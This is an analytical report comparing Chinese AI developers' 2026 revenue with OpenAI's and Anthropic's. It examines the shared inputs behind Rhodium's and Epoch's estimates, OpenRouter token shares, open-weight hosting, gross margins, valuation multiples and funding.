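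The total for the six firms on both lists rises by 7%, from $10.3 billion to $11.0 billion, but this is also a poor measure of growth. The figures for ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax are the same on both lists, probably because Epoch had no later numbers for them, although their sales almost certainly changed. The increases for Z.ai and DeepSeek are poor measures too, because Z.ai had started counting more of its businesses and DeepSeek's two figures are about two months apart.

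### The inputs both totals share

Two research groups arriving at about one-tenth might seem to confirm each other. A list of their inputs shows how little confirmation there is.

| Company | Rhodium | Epoch | Probable origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | $4.0 billion | $4.0 billion | unknown |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion | $2.4 billion | earnings call, 20 August |
| Z.ai | $1.6 billion | $1.8 billion | company disclosures, 31 August and 16 September |
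| Moonshot | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion | briefing for investors |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion | $0.8 billion | founder's statement, 26 August |
| DeepSeek | $0.5 billion | $1.0 billion | The Information, July and September |
| Kuaishou | about $0.4 billion | left out | probably company disclosures |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | $40 billion | press reports, August |
| Anthropic | $65 billion | $65 billion | press reports, August |

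Six of the eight companies on both lists, two American and four Chinese, have identical figures. The four Chinese figures total $8.2 billion, or three-quarters of Epoch's Chinese total. The figures for Z.ai and DeepSeek differ, but both groups seem to have relied on Z.ai's own announcements and on leaks to The Information about DeepSeek, from different dates.

If Moonshot gave its investors an inflated number, both totals are too high by the same amount. A mistake in ByteDance's figure would also affect both totals, and it matters more because that figure is the largest and the hardest to trace. Epoch published almost three weeks after Rhodium and could have taken the $4 billion from Rhodium's report. It could also have used ByteDance's 2026 sales target, which is also $4 billion. If ByteDance's true July figure were a quarter lower, each total would be $1 billion too high.

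Two groups of analysts with different purposes looked at the public evidence and mostly settled on the same numbers, so a copying error or an eccentric choice by one of them is less likely. But their agreement does not show that the original disclosures and leaks were accurate, and neither would a third total built from the same material.

### How the ratio moves

The comparison with the United States depends much more on which Chinese companies are counted than on the difference between the two totals, which has almost no effect.

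| Comparison | Chinese revenue | American revenue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhodium's seven businesses | $10.7 billion | $105 billion | 10.2% |
| Epoch's six firms | $11.0 billion | $105 billion | 10.5% |
| Four specialist developers, Rhodium's inputs | $3.9 billion | $105 billion | 3.7% |
| Four specialist developers, Epoch's inputs | $4.6 billion | $105 billion | 4.4% |
| Epoch's six firms, September figures for the US | $11.0 billion | $120 billion | 9.2% |
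| Z.ai and DeepSeek only, September on both sides | $2.8 billion | $120 billion | 2.3% |

The $120 billion in the last two rows is the September total for OpenAI (about $50 billion) and Anthropic (about $70 billion).

Only the last row uses September figures for every company. It is the latest comparison the evidence allows, but it covers just two Chinese firms, and the figure for one of them comes only from a leak. There is a good figure for Anthropic at the end of October, $81 billion, but no matching set for OpenAI and the Chinese companies.

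Because the American total is about ten times larger, an error in the Chinese total changes the ratio about ten times as much as an error of the same dollar amount in the American total. Adding $1 billion to the Chinese total raises the ratio by about one percentage point, while the American total would have to rise by about $11 billion to lower it by as much.

Errors of that size are quite possible. In late July, Axios (2026) reported an estimate from the investment research platform Funda that put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual rate at about $120 billion, with Anthropic earning about 60%. That is $15 billion more than the total Rhodium and Epoch used for roughly the same weeks, a difference larger than all the Chinese revenue in either estimate. Using Funda's total would lower Rhodium's ratio to 8.9%.

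Funda's number was probably too high for July. It implies about $72 billion for Anthropic, but the accounts the company published later fit $65 billion well. The $40 billion and $65 billion figures were both minimums, though, so the true total was probably somewhat above $105 billion.

Epoch was right to be slow to update OpenAI's figure. Axios had not yet corrected its $70 billion figure when Epoch's report came out. If Epoch had used that number, the American total would have been $135 billion and the ratio 8.1%.

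### Figures from different months

A ratio between the revenues of two fast-growing businesses means little unless both figures come from about the same time. Z.ai is the clearest example, as its annualized revenue rose from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August, while OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion.

Z.ai's revenue was 0.25% of the two American companies' combined total at the start of the year and 1.5% in the summer. Mixing the dates gives very different results. Dividing Z.ai's August revenue by the American total from January gives 5.3%, while dividing its January revenue by the August total gives 0.07%. The highest of the four percentages is about 75 times the lowest, although all the underlying numbers are sound.

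The same mistake is easy to make with the national totals. According to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*, an analysis by The Information from earlier in 2026 found that OpenAI and Anthropic took 89% of the nearly $80 billion that 34 leading AI start-ups were earning, or about $71 billion. Comparing that earlier figure with Epoch's $11 billion would suggest that the six Chinese firms earned 15% as much as the two American companies, which makes the gap look much smaller than it was.

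An out-of-date figure distorts the comparison more when the company is growing faster. The chart with You and Bye's article on Epoch AI's website shows the two American companies growing at a rate of 7.5 times a year in the first part of 2026, or about 18% a month. At that rate, an American figure one month out of date makes the ratio 18% too high, so that 10% looks like almost 12%. Z.ai grew by an average of 55% a month from January to August, so a figure one month old would understate its revenue by more than a third.

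Epoch's comparison has a mild form of this problem. Zhang and the South China Morning Post both date it to September, but only the Z.ai and DeepSeek figures are from that month. The American figures are from July or early August. Updating only the American figures lowers the ratio to 9.2%, but the other four Chinese firms were presumably growing too. If they grew by 14%, as the two American companies did over those weeks, the Chinese total would be about $12.2 billion and the ratio would return to 10.1%.

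Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot's own revenue targets for the end of 2026 add up to $9.4 billion, and those of OpenAI and Anthropic to more than $170 billion. If all five met their targets, the three Chinese firms' combined revenue would grow by about 80%, but it would rise only from 5.0% of the two American firms' revenue, on Epoch's figures, to at most 5.5%.

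## Why widely used Chinese models bring their developers little revenue

Chinese models process more than half of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many AI models. Yet the main Chinese developers earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. The Chinese developers charge much less per task, other companies collect much of what customers spend on open-weight models, and few consumers pay for Chinese apps. OpenRouter's figures also overstate how dominant Chinese models are, because its customers are unusually sensitive to price.

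### What OpenRouter's figures cover

The latest figures, from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), cover the week to 22 November. Six Chinese models processed 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter that week, and three American models processed 19 trillion. Two versions of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash alone processed 80 trillion.

The national totals seem to include only the nine most used models, which leaves 80 trillion tokens unaccounted for. A jump in the Chinese total in October supports this. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) reported that Chinese use rose 51% in a week when the whole platform grew by less than 4%. Chinese models would have gained 29 trillion tokens while the platform gained only 6 trillion. Most likely, some Chinese models that developers were already using moved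 into the top nine, so their existing use was added to the total. The Chinese and American shares are therefore both minimums.

Other widely quoted figures cover only American companies. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites two, one from Bloomberg and a slightly higher one from the financial site GuruFocus. The September figure below is the closest to the date of Rhodium's report and comes from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

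| Period in 2026 | Chinese share of OpenRouter tokens | Whose use |
|---|---|---|
| July | about 60% (Bloomberg) | American companies |
| First week of July | 63% (GuruFocus) | American companies |
| 7–13 September | at least 48% | all users |
| 5–11 October | at least 50% | all users |
| 16–22 November | at least 53% | all users |

The July and September figures cover different groups of users, so the table does not show a fall between them. Figures for earlier in the year are harder to use. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* cites CNBC for a Chinese share above 30% in every week since 8 February, with a peak of 46%. Chu also cites CNBC, but for a share of 6% to 13% in February, so the two figures cannot be the same measure.

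OpenRouter handles only a small part of the world's AI use. Its data leave out requests that customers send directly to a developer's API or through a cloud company, consumer apps, and models that companies run on their own servers. In mid-September, OpenRouter averaged 18 trillion tokens a day across all models, less than half of what Z.ai alone was processing at the end of August.

OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood* describes them as mostly cost-conscious independent developers and start-ups. Many use AI agents, and according to Dataconomy, OpenRouter's chief operating officer, Chris Clark, said that American firms use Chinese models especially heavily for agent work. A few customers running agents can generate more tokens than thousands of people asking a chatbot questions.

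Spending data from Ramp, which provides payment cards and expense software to American businesses, suggest a much smaller Chinese presence. Fortune (2026) reported that in July, 6.1% of Ramp customers that pay for AI paid a platform that serves open-weight and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January. The figure counts businesses rather than dollars, so it doesn't measure Chinese market share, and it misses firms that download a model and run it themselves. But it suggests that most American companies were not yet buying AI the way OpenRouter's customers do.

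### A lower price for each task

Rhodium compared what customers pay to have a model complete a standardized task. According to Huxiu, most leading Chinese models cost about $0.04 to $0.50 per task, even after price rises in 2026, while the top Claude models cost $2 to $4. Huxiu puts Chinese prices at between a tenth and a fiftieth of Claude's, though the ranges it reports allow for anything from a quarter to a hundredth.

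Price per task is a better measure than price per token because a model with a low price per token can lose some of its advantage by using more tokens for the same work. On a coding test that Z.ai designed, its GLM-5.3 used about 75,000 output tokens per task. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives 120,000 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57,000 for the more capable Claude Fable 5.

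Suppose customers run 900 tasks on a Chinese model at $0.20 each and 100 on a top Claude model at $3 each, and every task uses the same number of tokens. The Chinese model processes 90% of the tokens but brings in $180 to Claude's $300, or 37.5% of the revenue. At $0.04 a task, it would bring in $36, or about 11%.

Spending on OpenRouter follows this pattern. A commentary in Fortune (2026) cites an analysis in which Anthropic had about 12% of the platform's tokens but roughly half of the spending. Other models accounted for the remaining 88% of tokens and the other half of the spending, so customers paid about seven times as much per token for Claude as for other models on average.

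Many companies divide their work this way on purpose. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, who compared using the most advanced models for everyday work to driving a Ferrari to the supermarket. The start-up Lindy went further and moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek. Its chief executive told CNBC that this saved millions of dollars.

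Lindy's savings help explain why Chinese developers can win customers without earning much. Justin Summerville of OpenRouter told CNBC that Chinese open models cost 60% to 90% less than the leading American ones. At those prices, a customer that moves $100 of work from Claude to a Chinese model spends $10 to $40, so Anthropic loses $100 in revenue and the customer keeps most of it.

The price gap narrowed in some parts of the market during 2026. *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization* (Chen, 2026) reported in August that leading Chinese developers were raising prices and introducing commercial licenses. Moonshot later priced its Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. *110 posts tagged "ai-in-china"* (Willison, 2026) noted that this matched the price of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and was half that of Claude Opus 5.5. At the lower end of the market, OpenAI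 cut the API price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% on 30 July. Chinese developers may therefore find it easier to raise prices on their best models than on the cheap ones that process most of their tokens on OpenRouter.

### When other companies host the model

Customers who use an open-weight model often pay a third-party host instead of the developer. The host pays for computing power but not for training, and Rhodium found that hosts of Chinese models usually pay the developer no license fee.

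Epoch AI tracked one model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash. On 26 August 2026, Z.ai put it on OpenRouter at half price and published the weights under the MIT license, which lets anyone sell access without paying Z.ai. Other hosts began offering it within hours, and there were 12 a day later. By 15 September there were 26, eight of which charged less than Z.ai, according to Zhang.

Z.ai's share of the model's OpenRouter tokens fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days, while total use of the model rose 17%. In the table, 100 represents the model's daily use at the start of that period.

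| Daily use of GLM-5.3 Flash on OpenRouter | At the start | 20 days later |
|---|---|---|
| Through Z.ai | 88 | 26 |
| Through other hosts | 12 | 91 |
| Total | 100 | 117 |

The model became more popular, but Z.ai's own volume on the platform fell by about 70% and the other hosts' volume rose more than sevenfold.

Z.ai's price changed during the 20 days, so this is not a clean test of open weights. The half-price offer ended on 9 September, according to OpenRouter's *Z.ai* (2026), a page listing the model. This doubled Z.ai's price six days before Epoch's final count. Some customers may have left because of the increase, and some of the eight cheaper hosts may have been more expensive than Z.ai before it. But customers could switch to another host only because the weights were public. With a closed model, they would have had to pay the new price or change models.

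Price does not explain the whole shift either. Eighteen of the 26 hosts charged as much as Z.ai or more, and customers may have chosen some of them for speed, reliability or location. Airbnb told CNBC that it makes limited use of Chinese open-weight models, and only through certified US-based providers. Z.ai had already faced this kind of competition in July, when The Next Web (2026) reported that other hosts were selling its GLM-5.2 for less than Z.ai charged.

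Epoch estimated that DeepSeek receives an even smaller share, about 8% of what customers spend on its models through OpenRouter. The estimate excludes sales through DeepSeek's own API, through cloud companies and in China outside OpenRouter. Zhang describes the figure as a share of customers' total spending on DeepSeek's models, but the South China Morning Post specifies that it covers only spending through OpenRouter.

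Without that limit, the result is implausible. If DeepSeek's $1 billion of annualized revenue were 8% of all spending on its models, customers would be spending $12.5 billion a year on them, more than Rhodium's total for seven Chinese businesses.

OpenRouter probably contributes little to DeepSeek's revenue. DeepSeek's models processed 80 trillion tokens in the November week. At $0.14 per million tokens, the mid-2026 input price of DeepSeek's V4 Flash, those tokens would cost about $11 million, or nearly $600 million a year. DeepSeek's 8% share would be less than $50 million. Hosts' prices differ, and output tokens cost more than input tokens, but even twice that amount would be only a tenth of DeepSeek's annualized revenue.

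Only part of the other 92% is money that DeepSeek has lost. A company like Airbnb, which insists on an American provider, would not have bought from DeepSeek directly. Other customers came because competition among hosts kept the price low, and they might have chosen another model if DeepSeek had been the only seller. Some would have paid DeepSeek anyway, as GLM-5.3 Flash customers paid Z.ai while it had few competitors. Epoch's figures show who receives the money now, but not how much DeepSeek would earn from a closed model.

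The 8% also weakens a common argument about DeepSeek's popularity. Tian Feng, a Chinese technology analyst whom Chu quotes, found the company's lead on OpenRouter in October especially notable because it had raised its API prices in August. But most of the spending on its models there went to other hosts, which set their own prices. Many of those customers never paid DeepSeek's increase, so their continued use of its models is weak evidence that DeepSeek could charge more.

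### Few paying consumers and low subscription prices

The data firm QuestMobile counted about 380 million monthly users for ByteDance's Doubao and 170 million for Alibaba's Qwen, in addition to DeepSeek's 130 million. Only a small part of the use of these consumer apps produces subscription income.

OpenAI earns so much more from consumers because ChatGPT has some 900 million weekly users and its subscribers pay more. This is true even though a slightly smaller share of ChatGPT's users pay: 5%, compared with about 6.4% at MiniMax (1.77 million of 27.6 million monthly users).

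A standard plan for MiniMax's video generator, Hailuo, costs as little as 55 yuan ($8) a month, and a subscription to Z.ai's chatbot costs about 79 yuan ($12), while ChatGPT Plus starts at $20. MiniMax's average customer probably pays much less than the Hailuo price. Even if all of the company's $79 million revenue in 2025 had come from these 1.77 million customers, they would have paid less than $4 a month each.

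American developers also have some subscribers who pay far more than $20. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, found that about 7.3% of paying Claude subscribers were on Anthropic's most expensive individual plan, which starts at $100 a month.

Chinese developers would find it hard to charge such prices at home. AI Frontiers' *China and the US Are Running Different AI Races* points out that Doubao has been free since its launch, so consumers compare any subscription with a free product. The article adds that Chinese consumers have lower incomes and are less used to paying for software. Baidu and ByteDance can forgo subscription revenue more easily than a start-up can, because free AI can bring people to their other businesses.

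Selling more consumer subscriptions would still leave most of the revenue gap. If 5% of the users of Doubao, Qwen and DeepSeek paid $8 a month, the three apps would earn about $3.3 billion a year. That would raise Rhodium's total to $14 billion, or 13% of the American figure. This estimate is generous, because many people use more than one of these apps and would not pay for each. Even if subscribers paid ChatGPT's price of $20 a month, the Chinese total would reach only about 18% of the American figure.

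### Attempts to collect more of the money

A developer can keep more revenue by selling a model for a while before publishing the weights. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, ten days after the launch, and it again opened the API first with K3.1 Pro. Z.ai initially sold GLM-5.3 only through its own coding subscription, with the weights due about two weeks later, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026). Z.ai said it delayed the weights because of cybersecurity risk, but the delay also prevented others from selling the model while interest was highest.

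Moonshot also changed the license for K3, using a modified MIT license that requires some hosts to sign a separate commercial agreement. Businesses need this agreement if they sell model-as-a-service and their annualized revenue, including that of related companies, exceeds $20 million. Small hosts can still sell K3 without paying, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google cannot. The day after Moonshot published the weights, Dina (2026) reported in *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says* that Goldman Sachs thought Chinese developers could charge cloud companies to host their models.

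In August, Reuters reported that Moonshot was asking those three companies for up to 30% of their revenue from K3. The talks were at an early stage, and the two sides still had to agree on how to divide the money, how Moonshot could check the number of tokens sold, and what data it could see.

At a 30% revenue share, cloud companies would have to sell about $3.3 billion of K3 a year to add $1 billion to Moonshot's revenue. But shared revenue would be more profitable than most direct sales, since the cloud company pays for the computing power. If a customer spends $100 on K3 through a cloud company, Moonshot could keep up to $30. A direct sale of $100 at Z.ai's gross margin of about 25% in the first half of 2026 would leave $25 after the cost of serving the customer.

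Epoch doubts that Moonshot could enforce the license against a host that refused to pay. American copyright law generally requires a human author, but an automated training process produces a model's weights, so a court might find that nobody holds copyright in them. Moonshot would also have to prove which model a host was running and how much the host earned from it. A company that uses K3 only internally owes nothing in any case.

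These problems matter less with the largest cloud companies. They advertise the models they sell, so Moonshot can easily see which of them offer K3. Those that want early access to Moonshot's next model also have a commercial reason to cooperate. A medium-sized host with revenue just above $20 million has less to lose by ignoring the license.

Z.ai has reached revenue-sharing agreements with several Chinese and foreign cloud companies. Amazon added GLM-5.3 to its Bedrock service on 5 October and will pay Z.ai a share of revenue that depends on use, according to reports in the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily. Z.ai has not disclosed the percentage. K3 became available on Amazon's cloud in September, but news reports do not give the terms.

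The South China Morning Post said in October that it was too early to tell how much these arrangements would earn. Z.ai's 2026 accounts may give the first indication, though they will cover less than three months of sales through Bedrock and may not list the shared revenue separately.

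## Margins, valuations and the money raised against this revenue

Rhodium used its revenue estimates to work out how much Chinese AI companies depend on investors. For the model developers, it compared revenue with the cost of serving customers and with each company's valuation. Most of the Chinese developers have lower margins than Anthropic and higher valuations relative to revenue.

### What remains after serving customers

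Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the direct cost of serving customers, but not research or training costs. Z.ai's gross margin was 26% in the first half of 2026, so it spent about $74 on serving customers for every $100 of revenue.

| Business | Gross margin | Period |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, API sales only | 83% | July 2026 |
| Anthropic | 65% | not given |
| DeepSeek, whole company | 45% | July 2026 |
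| OpenAI | 39% | first quarter of 2026 |
| Z.ai | 26% | first half of 2026 |
| MiniMax | 18% | first half of 2026 |

Most of these figures appear in iFeng's summary of the Rhodium report. Huxiu adds the margins for OpenAI and for DeepSeek's API.

DeepSeek's margin is 83% on its API but 45% company-wide, probably because its chatbot is free. Nearly all its revenue comes from the API, so for every $100 of revenue, it spends $17 on serving API customers and $55 in total. The other $38 most likely goes to serving people who use the chatbot for free.

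The August price rise should have improved both margins. If usage had stayed the same, the smallest increase would have raised each $100 of revenue to $230 while costs stayed at $55, for a company-wide margin of 76%. Forkast puts DeepSeek's margin on "cloud access" at 70% to 80%, which is probably another estimate of the API margin.

Anthropic's gross margin is more than 80% on API revenue but only 65% overall. The overall figure is a little higher than it would be under OpenAI's method, because Anthropic records the cloud companies' share of sales as a marketing expense, which gross margin excludes. If half of Anthropic's sales went through cloud companies that kept 20%, deducting their share from revenue would lower the overall margin to about 61%.

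Margins at Z.ai and MiniMax fell as their sales grew, from 41% at Z.ai and 25% at MiniMax in 2025. Low prices alone don't explain the thin margins, since DeepSeek's API is cheap and very profitable. Z.ai's margin probably fell because its business moved from installations to the cloud. A bank that installs a model on its own servers pays for the hardware, but Z.ai pays for the computing power behind every cloud request.

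### Research costs more than customers pay

MiniMax made a gross profit of $20.8 million on revenue of $116.6 million in the first half of 2026, according to Huxiu's October analysis. But it spent $296.9 million on research and development, and its adjusted net loss was $293 million.

For every $100 that customers paid, MiniMax spent $82 on serving them and $255 on research. It said much of the increase in research spending went to cloud services for training. Developers have to pay for training before a new model brings in any revenue, and they usually start on the next model while the current one is still gaining customers.

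The higher sales in August would close only part of this gap. At an ARR of $800 million, MiniMax would take in $400 million in six months. With the same margin, it would keep $72 million, about a quarter of its first-half research spending. With Anthropic's margin, it would keep $260 million, almost enough to cover that spending. MiniMax therefore needs a better margin as well as more customers, and its research costs will probably keep rising.

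MiniMax's losses are already growing. Fortune (2026) reported an adjusted net loss of $250 million for all of 2025, and the company lost more than that in the first half of 2026. Z.ai lost 4.7 billion yuan ($680 million) in 2025 on revenue of about $105 million.

### Checking Rhodium's valuation multiples

A valuation multiple is a company's valuation divided by its annualized revenue. Rhodium's multiples range from 21 for Anthropic to 163 for DeepSeek. The press accounts don't include Rhodium's inputs, but calculating the multiples from known valuations and revenue figures gives the same results.

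| Company | Rhodium's multiple | Valuation | Annualized revenue that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 163 | $74 billion (July) | $0.45 billion (July) |
| Moonshot | 50 | $50 billion (August) | $1 billion (August) |
| Z.ai | 46 | $74 billion (implied) | $1.6 billion (August) |
| OpenAI | 34 | $852 billion (March) | $25 billion (first half of 2026) |
| Anthropic | 21 | $965 billion (May) | $45–47 billion (May) |

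The Chinese companies' multiples are consistent with revenue from July and August. Z.ai's valuation in the table comes from multiplying 46 by $1.6 billion, which gives about $74 billion, and its share price supports that figure. Fortune reported that Z.ai's market value at times passed HK$1 trillion ($128 billion) before its shares fell 40% in July. A 40% fall from $128 billion leaves about $77 billion.

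The American multiples are harder to trace. Multiplying OpenAI's multiple of 34 by the $40 billion that Rhodium used for its revenue gives a valuation of $1.36 trillion. Multiplying Anthropic's 21 by $65 billion gives $1.365 trillion. Both would be far above the companies' valuations in their last known funding rounds.

Older revenue figures give the same multiples at lower valuations. China AI Map pairs OpenAI's $852 billion valuation with $25 billion of revenue, a multiple of 34.1, and Anthropic's $965 billion valuation with $47 billion, a multiple of 20.5. A copy of Caixin's May cover story on the site Global Neighbours puts Anthropic's ARR at about $45 billion, which raises its multiple to 21.4.

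Rhodium therefore probably took its American multiples from the spring funding rounds, although it used summer revenue elsewhere in the same report. Less likely, it used share trades or expected listing prices that valued OpenAI and Anthropic at about $1.36 trillion each. Either way, multiplying Rhodium's multiples by its revenue figures is not a sound way to work out what either company was worth.

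The dates matter because a multiple shrinks quickly when revenue grows and the valuation doesn't change. In early 2026, PitchBook's *Ranking the AI Giants* (2026) calculated a multiple of 42 for OpenAI from a valuation of $840 billion and revenue of $20 billion. Dividing the March valuation of $852 billion by August's revenue gives 21. The same calculation for Anthropic gives 15.

Those two results are probably too low, since investors might well have paid more for both companies by August. Comparing companies in the spring and early summer avoids this problem. In June, TMTPost reported that Moonshot was valued at $31.5 billion, when its ARR was $300 million, a multiple of 105. That is about three times OpenAI's multiple of 34, whereas Rhodium's figures make Moonshot's multiple only one and a half times OpenAI's. If Rhodium did use the older American revenue, it understated how much more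 investors were paying per dollar of Chinese revenue.

OpenAI's multiple is also high partly because it reports some partner sales net. China AI Map estimates that OpenAI's $25 billion in revenue would have been about $33 billion under Anthropic's method, which would lower the multiple to 26.

DeepSeek's valuation multiple of 163 times revenue was out of date within a week. At the $1 billion of annualized revenue reported on 24 September, a $74 billion valuation is 74 times revenue. DeepSeek's price rise in August could explain the whole drop, so the original multiple reflected its low prices at least as much as investors' enthusiasm.

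### Fast growth or overpayment

The best argument for high multiples is that revenue growth has already brought some of them down. Moonshot's $31.5 billion valuation in June was 105 times its revenue at the time, but only about 32 times the revenue it reported for August. Z.ai's multiple fell from about 128, when its market value peaked and its ARR was $1 billion, to 46 by the end of August, partly because its shares fell and partly because its revenue rose by 60%.

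Moonshot's revenue has probably grown at least as fast as its valuation, although Huxiu's October article says the valuation grew faster. The valuation rose 12.5-fold, from about $4 billion at the end of 2025 to $50 billion in August. Revenue rose tenfold between March and August alone, and Moonshot seems to have earned very little before March.

Huxiu argues that investors' high valuations assume the developers will eventually receive more of what customers now pay to third-party hosts, through revenue sharing, company contracts and subscriptions. Amazon and Uber also lost money for years while they built up their customer base, but Huxiu points out that a model developer has to start paying for its next product before the last one has earned back its cost.

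DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai had a combined valuation of about $198 billion, or 11% of OpenAI and Anthropic's at their spring funding rounds, but their combined revenue was only 3% of the American companies'. If investors valued a dollar of revenue equally in both countries, the three Chinese developers' revenue would have to rise almost fourfold relative to the American companies' to justify their valuations.

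Meeting the companies' own December targets would close very little of this gap, so investors must be counting on growth continuing well beyond 2026 or on American developers slowing down.

Gross margins strengthen the case that investors are overpaying for Z.ai. Z.ai earns 26 cents of gross profit on each dollar of revenue, while Anthropic earns 65 cents. Rhodium's valuation-to-revenue multiples imply that investors paid about $177 for each dollar of Z.ai's annual gross profit, compared with $32 for Anthropic's. Z.ai's margin could improve as the company grows, but so far it has fallen.

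Competition among investors could also push up the prices of these companies. In Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Draws More Funding in Six Months Than All of 2025*, Alan Song of SoftBank China Capital warned that investors who do not decide quickly will lose their chance. Other investors in the article said they still looked for a lead in technology and a business that could grow, but investors who rush have less time to check how a developer calculated its ARR.

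Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* describes a comparison Chinese commentators make with a children's game in which players pass a flower around while a drum beats, and whoever holds it when the drum stops loses. The comparison fits private funding rounds fairly well, because investors in Moonshot can profit if the public later pays more for its shares, even if the business never earns enough to justify the price.

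The evidence that investors overpaid is stronger for Z.ai than for DeepSeek. Z.ai was already trying to increase its sales, and its margin was low and falling. DeepSeek had a high API margin, had barely tried to earn money from its chatbot, and doubled its reported revenue soon after raising prices. DeepSeek's investors were still taking a large risk, since Forkast says the company is valued like national infrastructure, which gives little idea of what profits they expect.

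### Why the start-ups depend on shareholders

DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax together raised 179 billion yuan ($27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, up from about 9 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) in all of 2025. The 2026 figure includes stock market listings and later share sales as well as private funding. None of the four was listed in 2025, so the two totals are comparable.

The companies' half-year accounts, press reports and estimated monthly sales over the summer suggest that the four earned roughly $900 million from customers in the same eight months, or about $1 for every $30 they raised from investors.

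The 179 billion yuan went to the four start-ups, though a summary at the top of Huxiu's October article wrongly gives it as the total for the whole industry. iFeng puts equity investment in all Chinese AI companies up to 21 August at 282 billion yuan ($42 billion), so the four received nearly two-thirds of the money if both figures count the same kinds of deals.

Some of the 179 billion yuan may not have arrived by the end of August. Z.ai raised about 4 billion yuan when it listed and 27 billion in a July share sale. DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion (about 50 billion yuan) in June, according to Semafor. These deals make up less than half the total. The rest must have come from Moonshot, MiniMax and perhaps DeepSeek's second round, which was still unfinished.

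Start-ups rely on shareholders because they have little to offer a bank as security. Much of their value lies in their researchers' knowledge, which a bank cannot seize if a loan goes bad. State investment has focused on chips, and Rhodium expects that to continue. According to Huxiu's account of the Rhodium report, state funds and investment platforms have supplied 47% of equity investment in AI chips and servers since 2023, and banks, mainly state-owned, have supplied another 14%. Private investors supplied most of the money for models and applications.

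DeepSeek has even fewer funding options, because geopolitical constraints confine its fundraising to China, according to a Reuters report cited by Semafor. It can also draw on its founder's hedge fund, but that fund trades Chinese shares, so a weak Chinese stock market could reduce both the fund's profits and the money DeepSeek can raise from investors.

### The larger companies can borrow

Rhodium's conclusion that expansion depends on the stock market fits the start-ups better than the companies building most of the data centers. The data center builders account for nearly all of the 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) that Rhodium expects Chinese firms to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026. Rhodium forecasts that this spending will exceed 1.2 trillion yuan in 2027. American data center investment in 2026 is about $800 billion, almost six times the Chinese figure for that year.

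The 932 billion yuan also seems to cover more than the 13 companies Rhodium surveyed. Tian and Wright attribute the spending to those 13, but they name ByteDance, which is not on their list, as the largest contributor to this year's increase.

Large Chinese companies can borrow cheaply. According to Huxiu, the median rate on Tencent's long-term yuan loans was 2.8% in 2025, while the five largest American cloud companies paid an average of about 4.4% on their long-term bonds. Chinese banks readily accept data centers as collateral and require less disclosure than bond investors do. In September, ByteDance reportedly borrowed $29.6 billion from about 30 banks outside mainland China.

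Borrowing is limited by the income available to repay it. In 2025, 57% of the big Chinese cloud companies' revenue depended on domestic consumption, mainly through shopping, entertainment and advertising. Chinese households are spending cautiously, and a price war with JD.com and Meituan was the main reason Alibaba's e-commerce profit fell 44% in its last financial year. The start-ups also rent computing power from these cloud companies, so if they lost investor funding, some of the new data centers could have fewer paying customers.

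### The fall in share prices

China's STAR 50 index fell 43% between late July and 20 November, according to a New York Times report that Stan cites. The index covers companies on Shanghai's STAR Market. Z.ai and MiniMax trade in Hong Kong, so the index does not measure how far their shares fell over the autumn.

The share prices of Z.ai and MiniMax had already proved volatile. Z.ai's shares reached HK$1,993 on 29 May, and Lee reported in *From scarcity to execution* that both companies then lost more than 40% of their market value in two weeks. Z.ai's shares recovered but fell again in July after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. That fall after a rival's launch suggests investors had little confidence that Z.ai would keep its customers.

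When a company's share price falls, selling shares to fund research dilutes existing shareholders more. At a valuation of $74 billion, Z.ai could raise $5 billion by selling new shares worth about 7% of its existing value. If its valuation fell by 43%, as the STAR 50 did, raising the same amount would require selling shares worth about 12% of the reduced valuation.

The market's fall had not cut off funding by early October. Z.ai raised $5 billion from new shares and interest-free convertible bonds on 13 September, after the eight months covered by Rhodium's count. In October, Peng reported that Tencent was backing DeepSeek's second round, which CNBC's sources thought might reach $15 billion. DeepSeek still has the most direct reason to worry about the STAR 50, because it plans to list on the STAR Market in 2027.
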